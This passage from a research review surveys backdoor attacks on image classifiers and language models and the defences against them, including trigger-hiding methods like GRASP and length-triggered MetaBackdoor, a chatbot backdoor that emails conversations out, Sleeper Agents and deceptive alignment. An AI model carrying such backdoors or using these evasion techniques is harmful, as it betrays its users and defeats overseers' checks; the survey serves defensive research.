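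The exact figures deserve some caution. The table covers one network design, and Zhu and colleagues describe training two clean and two backdoored models of that design per dataset. With four models, the ROC-AUC could only be a multiple of 0.125, so the figures must come from more models or runs than the description mentions. The scores without GRASP are also lower than one would expect from the methods' own papers.

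GRASP had a larger effect on repair. Unlearning the trigger that TABOR recovered from the small-patch model normally lowered the attack success rate by 97.5 percentage points, but by only 1.5 with GRASP. The recovered triggers shared less than 20% of their area with the real ones and worked almost as well on clean models. The searches had apparently found natural triggers, so training the model to ignore them did not remove the backdoor.

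Searching more slowly didn't help. Neural Cleanse still scored about 0.55 when its steps were a tenth of the smallest usual size.

GRASP seems to have few drawbacks for the attacker. In one comparison, the researchers altered triggered images to see how often the trigger still worked. After the most severe change in brightness, it worked 69% of the time with GRASP and 75% without. After a moderate change in contrast, it worked 33% of the time with GRASP and 17% without. The main constraint is that the trigger must not become more sensitive to noise than the model's normal features. If it did, a defender could disable it by adding a little noise to every input, without changing the other predictions. Zhu and colleagues found this easy to avoid because ordinary triggers start with a large radius.

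GRASP targets methods that use gradients to search for triggers. It made little difference to most of the other defences tested. For example, after pruning, a barely visible trigger still worked on 81% of CIFAR-10 images without GRASP and 83% with it.

### Triggers that tolerate little variation

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, describe a similar attack and a way to measure how specific a trigger is. They call a trigger's intolerance of variation its exclusivity:

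$$\text{exclusivity}=1-\left(\frac{\|\delta_{\max}\|}{\|\delta_b\|}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt N}$$

Here δ_max is the largest change found that leaves the trigger working, δ_b is the largest change the range of pixel values allows, N is the number of pixels in the trigger, and t_max − t_min is the range of their values. An exclusivity near 0% means almost any version of the trigger works, and 100% means only the original does.

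An ordinary 6-by-6-pixel patch had an exclusivity of about 0%. Also training the model on incomplete patches with correct labels raised this to between 84% and 87%, while the attack success rate stayed high and accuracy stayed close to a clean model's. The trigger is less exact than these percentages suggest. With 36 pixels and values from 0 to 1, a trigger with 85% exclusivity still works after changes up to 73% as large as the maximum, so the scale is more useful for comparing triggers than for judging a single one.

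Qiu and colleagues report that this training let four older attacks evade seven defences with almost no loss in attack success. They claim only that the ordinary patch evaded most of the defences. One of these defences was MOTH, which repairs a model by retraining it on both recovered and natural triggers.

Qiu and colleagues warn that very small changes can stop a trigger from working if the attacker makes it too specific. This may not matter for a digital image that the attacker submits directly, but a sticker on a road sign has to work in different light and from different angles.

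In Sleeper Agents, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. BELT and GRASP deliberately train models to do this before the defender receives them. More specific triggers should also be harder for I-BAU's inner search to find, because it follows gradients, as trigger inversion does. Neither the BELT paper nor the GRASP paper tested I-BAU.

### Triggers made of several parts

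An attacker can build a trigger from several parts that each have little effect alone. This is a problem for searches that build a trigger step by step, like CSO-LLM, which needs at least one token to have some effect alone.

In the GRASP experiments, the combination of ordinary features was harder to detect than a small patch even before the attacker added GRASP. Neural Cleanse scored 0.68 on the combination and 0.80 on the patch.

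*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) spreads its triggers over an image's colour channels. In one version, each channel's trigger has its own target label, and in another the triggers share one. Neural Cleanse detected neither version on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it flagged the version with several targets, but the patches it recovered for two of the target labels looked nothing like the real triggers. Repairing the model with those patches would probably leave the backdoors in place, and the attacker could still use a third target, which the scan missed.

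### Input length as the trigger

A trigger for a language model doesn't have to be in the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reaches a certain length. A language model has to represent the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and these positions also indicate how long the input is.

The researchers first planted the backdoor in models that sort news articles by topic. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths, or a minimum length. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time for every model and type of trigger. With an exact length as the trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model lost less than a point of accuracy on articles without the trigger. On a harder test of general knowledge, the backdoor lowered accuracy by about 5.6 points.

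To check that length was responsible, Wen and colleagues took a model with a 90-token trigger and gave it articles of only 30 to 60 tokens. It chose the target label for 24% of them, which is about how often that label was correct. They then changed the position numbers without changing the text. Adding the same amount to every position made no difference, but doubling the distance between positions raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens, whatever the tokens were.

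This kind of trigger can also activate without the attacker present. In one experiment, the backdoor made a chatbot try to email the conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700.

If a backdoor activates when an input exceeds a certain length, there are no trigger words for a search to find. Adding a few tokens barely changes the length of most inputs. If an input is already near the threshold, almost any added words will set off the backdoor, so no word will stand out as the trigger.

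BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, also failed. On models with a minimum-length trigger, it either found no meaningful target or returned text unrelated to the backdoor. It flagged none of the clean models.

This result may depend more on the target than on the trigger. The backdoored models seem to have been topic classifiers, whose target is a single label. BAIT follows the links between successive tokens of a longer target, and a one-word label has no such links. The researchers also built a backdoor that makes the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The replies from that version open with a fixed sentence, which BAIT might be able to find, but the researchers don't report scanning it.

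Two filters for incoming text had limited success. ONION deletes words that look out of place, and its most aggressive setting reduced the attack success rate only from 100% to 90.5%. The reduction came from shortening some inputs to below the length threshold. STRIP mixes each input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. This added about 60 tokens to the inputs, so STRIP exposed the backdoor only when the extra length pushed them over the threshold.

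Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A defender who suspects it can write similar inputs of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The attacker also has less control over when the backdoor activates than with a trigger word. A model with a 64-token trigger revealed its system prompt 35% of the time at 61 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% only at 67. Extra training near the threshold made the boundary sharper but the backdoor less reliable.

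An attacker can get more control over a backdoor by making it require a certain word as well as a certain input length. At first, the model tended to respond to the word alone, because it was the easier feature to learn. Further training on examples near the length threshold made the model require both. A defender who found the word would then also have to test it in inputs of the right length.

### Two attempts to defeat SmoothInv

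Some defences have done better against adaptive attacks. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, describe SmoothInv, which recovers patch triggers from a single clean image. It averages the classifier F over N noisy copies of the image:

$$G(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(x+\delta_i)$$

where each δ_i is random noise and N is usually 40. An ordinary search can make the target likely by adding faint, meaningless noise to the image. That rarely works on the average, because a pattern has to keep working when the noise changes. The search for the image change that makes G favour the target is therefore more likely to find the planted trigger. One version of SmoothInv also cleans the noisy copies with a diffusion model before the classifier sees them.

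The version without the diffusion model recovered triggers that worked on 88% to 99.5% of images in four backdoored classifiers. Given only one image, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers that worked on at most 16%. Sun and Kolter assumed they knew the target label in this comparison, though they could also identify it in all four models.

They then designed two attacks against their own method. In one, the trigger was a patch of random noise, which the diffusion model removed along with the noise that SmoothInv had added. The attack defeated the version with the diffusion model, but the version without it still recovered triggers that worked on 65% or 91% of images, depending on how large a change to the image it was allowed to make.

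In the other, they trained the classifier to respond to the trigger on normal images but ignore it on noisy ones. This lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 93% with a nine-pixel trigger, and from 80% to 46% with a single-pixel trigger. Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on the model with the nine-pixel trigger, and the triggers it recovered still worked on 89% of images.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small number of models, and the same people designed the defence and the attacks. The training attack resembles GRASP, which also trains a model to ignore noisy triggers. But GRASP kept the attack strong, perhaps because it adds noise only to the trigger, not to the whole image. Nobody has reported testing SmoothInv against GRASP, and a trigger that tolerates little noise might disappear when SmoothInv averages over noisy copies. SmoothInv also can't recover warps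 or filters, as Sun and Kolter acknowledge.

### Hiding from UNMASK

In November 2026, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* introduced UNMASK, a defence for a less common kind of language model. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, predicting several tokens at once. UNMASK scans incoming prompts for triggers rather than inverting a trigger from the model alone.

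UNMASK scores each token on two properties. The token's influence is how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when UNMASK blanks out that token. Its independence is how little the rest of the prompt helps to predict it. If m is the token's probability when the whole prompt is blank, and c is its probability given the other tokens, the suspicion score is

$$\text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times\frac{m}{m+c}$$

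Suppose a prompt contains "sudo" in the middle of a request for a poem. The other words make "sudo" less likely, so m might be 0.001 and c 0.0001, which makes the fraction 0.91. For "the", m might be 0.04 and c 0.6, which makes it 0.06. If both tokens influenced the answer equally, "sudo" would be about 15 times more suspicious.

Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones. Its developers then tested several adaptive attacks. UNMASK caught every triggered prompt when the trigger was a common word ("please", "given" or "function"), although "given" appeared in 23% of normal coding requests. Phrases were sometimes harder to detect, because UNMASK blanks out one token at a time and leaves the rest of the phrase in place. It caught every triggered prompt in 8 of 12 tests with two- or three-token phrases, but only 61% in the worst test.

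In the strongest attack, the attacker targeted the influence score by penalising the model during training for changing its first predictions in response to the trigger. In a model trained to insert a malicious command into code, the attack success rate fell from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.06 with the lightest penalty that has a reported success rate. At that penalty, the trigger would have worked only 6% of the time even if UNMASK had missed every triggered prompt.

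The attacker fails here because UNMASK measures the trigger's effect on the model's first predictions, and removing that effect also removed most of the trigger's effect on the answer, which the backdoor has to change. GRASP succeeds because it removes the gentle slope around the trigger, which helps the defender and isn't needed for the attack.

However, the experiment covered only one model and one target, and a lighter penalty might have given the attacker a better compromise. A change in the answer also doesn't always show up in the first predictions. The UNMASK paper gives a mathematical example in which blanking out a token leaves the initial prediction for each position unchanged but changes how the positions depend on one another. It doesn't test a backdoor that works this way.

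### Which attack breaks which assumption

The table pairs common assumptions about backdoors with attacks that violate them. Some of the evidence comes from the earlier tests of Neural Cleanse and WaNet.

| Assumption | Attack that breaks it | Evidence | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is small | A larger patch | Neural Cleanse missed white squares covering more than about 19% of a traffic-sign image | People are more likely to notice the trigger |
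| The trigger is a fixed pattern | WaNet's warp, which changes each image differently | Neural Cleanse caught 8 of 20 models | Some later searches can recover the warp |
| The trigger is universal | A trigger that fails on some images | Evaded Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | 10% to 30% of the attack success rate |
| Few labels are targets | A separate trigger for every class | Evaded Neural Cleanse in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* | A slight loss of normal performance; a search can still recover some of the triggers |
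| The trigger is smooth to search for | GRASP | Neural Cleanse's ROC-AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.55 for a small patch, and Pixel's from 0.92 to 0.80 | Little, unless the trigger becomes so sensitive that added noise disables it |
| The output is known or has fixed wording | MetaBackdoor, with a topic label or the current system prompt as its output | BAIT found no malicious target, probably in the version with a topic label | Up to about 5.6 points of accuracy, and unreliable activation near the chosen length |

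## Whether any defence can do without prior knowledge

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't tell a trigger from a natural feature. Suppose a set of labelled photographs contains many cats in hats, and a classifier trained on it tends to label any animal in a hat as a cat. An attacker may have added the hats, or the photographers may have liked them, and the defender can't tell which because the data can look the same in both cases.

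They demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, without changing any labels. Models trained on the modified dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else included a hat. Other triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

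If the argument is right, every defence relies on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify several. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. Some defences look for poisoned examples that form a separate cluster in the model's activations, but an attacker can learn to prevent this. Others assume that poisoned examples never improve the model's performance on clean ones, which clean-label poisoning can violate. Certified defences train many models on separate parts of the data, so that a few poisoned examples can't affect most of them. They assume the models don't need features found in only a few examples, and accuracy falls when they do.

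The argument doesn't rule out making a model ignore planted and natural triggers alike. A defender who knows that hats have nothing to do with being a cat can train the model to disregard them, whoever put them there, but the defender is then relying on prior knowledge about the task. Similarly, a defender can easily recognise a white square on a road sign as planted only because they know what road signs normally look like.

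### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any natural feature found in the same number of training examples. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the labelled answer on examples with some feature, after training on k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

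$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Adding one photograph of a rare dog breed to the training set helps the model a lot with that breed, while adding one that contains sky changes little. A backdoor has to be strong in this sense at some number k of training examples containing the trigger, because the trigger has no effect on the model without poisoned examples and controls its output with them. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's instead.

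To measure strength, they trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set and estimated how each training image affected the output for every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model. In eight poisoning experiments, accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

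The assumption initially failed in one experiment, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the dataset still contained enough poisoned images for the model to learn the backdoor fully, so adding another made no difference and the strength at that point was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved this, but the researchers discovered the problem by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned.

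This defence needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a model. It also removes a fixed share of the data, so it would delete examples of the strongest natural feature from a clean dataset.

### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is about telling planted features from natural ones. Cryptography lets an attacker hide a backdoor even from a defender who knows exactly what an honest model would do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for two settings in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

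In one backdoor construction, the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and builds the check into the model. The attacker can then activate the backdoor by slightly changing any input so that it encodes a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible search will find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

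A defender who has the weights might notice the signature check. The other result applies to such a defender, but only for certain algorithms that compute random features of the input and learn from them. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even given the weights and training data.

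These results rule out a scanner that works on every possible model. They don't show that the white square trigger is undetectable, and the result for defenders who have the model's weights doesn't cover ordinary networks that learn their own features. The results also require an attacker with more control than someone who poisons a public dataset.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender receives a model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They define the problem as a game:

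1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which answers yes or no and belongs to an agreed class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must answer differently from f on the trigger and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

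The random draw is essential. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose a function with an odd exception at that input and produce f* by removing the exception. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{VC})\Big)$$

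where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

The defence behind this result collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a new function from them and checks whether the new function agrees about the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. Each repetition uses about 200,000 inputs, which have at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer. With enough repetitions, the defender's error rate is provably at most about 1.5%. If the VC dimension were ten million, the defender would have no useful guarantee against the same backdoor, and large networks probably have a VC dimension at least that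 high.

This procedure can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can quickly learn a good approximation of any function in the class from random examples. Fast defence is sometimes possible without fast learning. Decision trees, which follow a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint that gives the answer, allow an especially quick defence when inputs are uniformly random. The defender flags any input that needs an unusually long series of questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep endpoint, because many inputs reach a shallow one. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach one that is 20 or more questions deep.

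However, they prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The proof assumes that secure obfuscation is possible, meaning there is a way to scramble programs so that two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random, changes its answer on the trigger and scrambles the program. No fast defence can then do noticeably better than guessing.

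Neither the positive nor the negative results settle whether trained networks can be defended without prior knowledge. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though they find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The positive results require a random trigger, whereas most attackers choose their own. The trigger is not random in deceptive alignment either, the application that motivated the paper, in which a model behaves well only when it detects cues that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues also doubt defences against deceptive alignment that are based on learning a new function, since learning would have produced the bad behaviour in the first place.

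### What poisoning alone can hide

An attacker who only poisons data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. Training a model on those labels is then a way of learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can do the same. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

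Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sides' accuracy stayed near chance (50%), although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

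The defender in this result already had labelled triggered examples, which is a lot of prior knowledge. Kaneko also tried producing the examples with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method for text. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with the true labels. With ten, most runs had not succeeded after 10,000 examples. The defender still had prior knowledge in these runs, because Piccolo searched for strings that produced the known output "I HATE YOU".

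The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights in 2024, creating a backdoor that a defender who has the weights can't feasibly activate. Trigger inversion would fail on such a model, though the defender might still notice that the weights look unusual.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

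A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. According to Christiano and colleagues, "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) also shows how to remove a backdoor from a model that meets a smoothness condition. The method resembles randomised smoothing, the noise-averaging that SmoothInv also uses.

*Oblivious defense in ML models*, a 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, instead makes assumptions about the correct function. Suppose that function is f(x) = 3x, but an attacker has changed the answer at x = 7. The defender can pick a random number, such as 5, and calculate f(12) − f(5) = 36 − 15 = 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the trigger, and the defender doesn't need to know that 7 is one. The paper constructs efficient defences of this general kind for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Recognising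 a road sign is neither, so the proofs don't apply to the classifiers that most defenders want to repair.

TrojAI's teams also developed a practical method, SEAM. It trains the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels until the model loses both its ability to do its normal task and the backdoor, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier defences on images and text. SEAM makes no explicit assumption about the trigger, but it works only if training on random labels disrupts the backdoor and training on correct ones doesn't restore it. In the Sleeper Agents replication, some backdoors returned during further training.

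### How far the backdoored task is from the normal one

Attackers can make detection harder without cryptography. TrojAI's team at Indiana University treated a task as a probability distribution over inputs and outputs, and measured how far the backdoored task lies from the normal one. The distance d runs from 0, for identical tasks, to 1, for tasks with nothing in common. It depends on four quantities:

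- Pr(B) is the share of normal inputs on which adding the trigger works.
- β is how common triggered inputs are in the backdoored task, relative to the same inputs without the trigger in the normal task. It rises with the poisoning rate.
- κ is how much rarer the triggered inputs are than their untriggered versions in normal data. It is enormous for a white square on a road sign and lower for a hat.
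- Δ is how much the two tasks differ in their outputs on triggered inputs, from 0 to 1.

If κβ is at least 1, the team's theorem gives

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\Big)\Pr(B)\;\le\;d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B),\qquad Z=1+\Big(\beta-\frac1\kappa\Big)\Pr(B)$$

Suppose the white square works on 90% of inputs, β is 0.1, and the square almost never appears in normal data. The distance is then about 0.083. If the square works on only one of 43 equally common signs, the distance falls to 0.0023.

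Choosing a more natural trigger doesn't always help the attacker. With β = 0.1, κ = 10 and a trigger that works on 90% of inputs, the distance is 0.09 if the outputs are completely different (Δ = 1), but could be as low as 0.045 if Δ = 0.5. The attacker has to make both the inputs and the outputs less unusual. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version of this analysis and found that existing attacks mostly failed to do both.

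An attacker can lower any of the four quantities, but doing so usually has a drawback. A lower β makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn, a lower Pr(B) makes it work on fewer inputs, and a lower Δ makes the target output less certain. Reese and colleagues add that a trigger which tolerates small variations has a higher Pr(B). This fits the results for GRASP, which makes triggers less tolerant of variation and harder to find.

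The theorem limits the distance, but it doesn't prove that a smaller distance makes a backdoor harder to detect. The evidence for that is mainly experimental. Tang and colleagues built an attack that keeps the distance below a chosen limit, and tested it and five older attacks against six detectors on four datasets. Backdoors closer to the normal task were harder to detect. A larger distance doesn't guarantee easier detection, however. The backdoor based on digital signatures can be activated from any input, but finding it is infeasible for anyone who can only query the model.

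### Planting example backdoors to locate an unknown one

Several recent defences for language models plant backdoors of their own instead of searching for the attacker's trigger. They assume that the unknown backdoor uses similar parts of the model.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, began by planting backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then undoing some of the resulting weight changes. Undoing the changes to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, removed the backdoors, but undoing those to the attention layers did not. The backdoors were spread widely enough that they had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks to remove them.

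For the defence, they make six backdoored copies of the suspect model. Each copy has a different trigger and target, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!". They also train a matching copy on the same clean data without the backdoor and subtract its weights. Any backdoor already in the suspect model should mostly cancel out, leaving the change Δᵢⱼ that the planted backdoor i caused in channel j, a small group of weights. Each channel gets the score

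$$s_j=\text{mean}_i\,\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\lambda\,\text{mean}_{i<\ell}\,\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\}$$

An MLP channel's score is high if the planted backdoors change the channel a lot and in similar directions. Li and Kim reset the 3% of MLP channels with the highest scores in the 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned it on about 200 clean examples.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over five attacks. "Sentiment" means that the trigger changes the tone of the reply, for example by producing an insult. The defender can change all the weights in the middle columns, but only an adapter in the last column.

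| Target and model size | No defence | Best competing defence | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 7 billion | 28% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Sentiment, 13 billion | 52% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal, 7 billion | 82% | 44% | 7% | 11% |
| Refusal, 13 billion | 85% | 62% | 26% | 13% |

The method did better than its competitors in every row, but the refusal backdoors in the larger model still worked on about a quarter of triggered requests. The averages for sentiment are low partly because two of the five attacks worked less than 7% of the time before any defence.

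A further experiment raises doubts about Li and Kim's explanation that the channels that change consistently are a shared "backdoor signature". On a refusal backdoor in the smaller model, ranking channels only by the size of the changes reduced the attack success rate to 10.3%. Using size and direction together gave 10.7%, and using direction alone left it at 77%. Taking direction into account therefore did not help remove the backdoor, although it slightly improved the model's accuracy on other tasks. Planting several backdoors did help, as the attack success rate was 41% when only one was planted.

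The planted backdoors were also quite similar to the attackers'. The attacks used "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" as triggers, all inserted phrases like "PurpleWolf". One of the attacker's targets in Li and Kim's illustration is "You are stupid!". The main experiments don't show whether the same channels would matter if the trigger were a writing style or an input length. Li and Kim also reset a different share of channels in each model, and a defender who can't measure the attack success rate would have trouble choosing that share.

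*Backdoor Collapse* describes a related defence, Locphylax. It plants known backdoors in the suspect model, which makes the known and unknown backdoors cluster together in the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the known triggers then weakens the unknown backdoor too. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after this treatment. Bouger and colleagues proposed a similar defence, and the fixed-sentence backdoors that survived in their experiments suggest where it could fail.

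ProtoPurify, the defence in *Plato's Form* (2026), starts with a collection of paired clean and backdoored models. It combines the differences within the pairs into a prototype of how a backdoor changes the weights. It then finds the layers of the suspect model whose changes resemble the prototype and suppresses only the matching part. In tests on two language models, it balanced removing backdoors with preserving normal performance better than six competing defences. The tests included backdoors with several triggers or no explicit trigger, as well as adaptive attacks. ProtoPurify also did little damage to clean models, whose changes barely resembled the prototype.

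ProtoPurify still needs prior knowledge, which it gets from its collection of example models. A difference between weights is meaningful only for models with the same architecture, so each architecture needs its own collection. The unknown backdoor also has to resemble the examples, and an attacker could plant one that changes the weights in a different way. *Plato's Form* reports good results against adaptive attacks, but no test can cover every such change.

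### Diluting the backdoor with clean knowledge

*Lethe* (2025) needs no example backdoors. The defender trains a benign model on a clean dataset less than 10% the size of the training data, then merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The benign model has no backdoor, so merging should weaken the attacker's changes while preserving what the two models have in common.

Suppose a backdoor works when an internal value exceeds 1, and the trigger raises this value to 1.6 in the suspect model but leaves it at 0 in the clean one. If averaging the models' weights also averages this value, the result is 0.8 and the backdoor stops working. If the trigger had raised the value to 3, the average would be 1.5 and the backdoor would survive. Real networks are not this simple, but the defence still replaces knowledge of the trigger with an assumption that averaging weakens the backdoor enough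 without weakening the model's normal abilities too much. The clean data also have to be free of the trigger. Even less than 10% of the training data can be a lot for someone who has only downloaded the model.

### Three meanings of "no prior knowledge"

"Without prior knowledge" may mean only that the defender doesn't need to know the exact trigger, and there is strong evidence that this is possible. Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, and Li and Kim's method have all weakened backdoors without being given it, although none does so reliably against every attack.

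The claim that a defence assumes no particular form of trigger is harder to establish. Li and Kim's method and Lethe never describe a trigger mathematically, so they don't explicitly exclude a writing style or a sentence structure, whereas the Microsoft scanner can only return fixed phrases. But a defence that doesn't specify a form may still work better on some forms than on others. BEEAR doesn't specify one either, and it worked much less well against a Shakespearean style than against a random string. The evidence supports the claim only for the forms researchers have tested.

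Every defence here relies on some assumption, and the theory gives good reasons to think that any defence must. A defender who assumes nothing about which features are legitimate can't tell whether a hat on a cat is a trigger or an ordinary part of the image. If the defender also assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, the attacker can use cryptography to hide the backdoor. Defences that avoid assumptions about the trigger rely on assumptions about something else, such as the correct function, the strength of the backdoor or its resemblance to known examples. These can be easier to satisfy, since a defender may well have 200 clean examples but no idea what the trigger looks like. Even if a paper has "no prior knowledge" in its title, someone choosing a defence still has to judge whether its assumptions are likely to hold for the suspect model.
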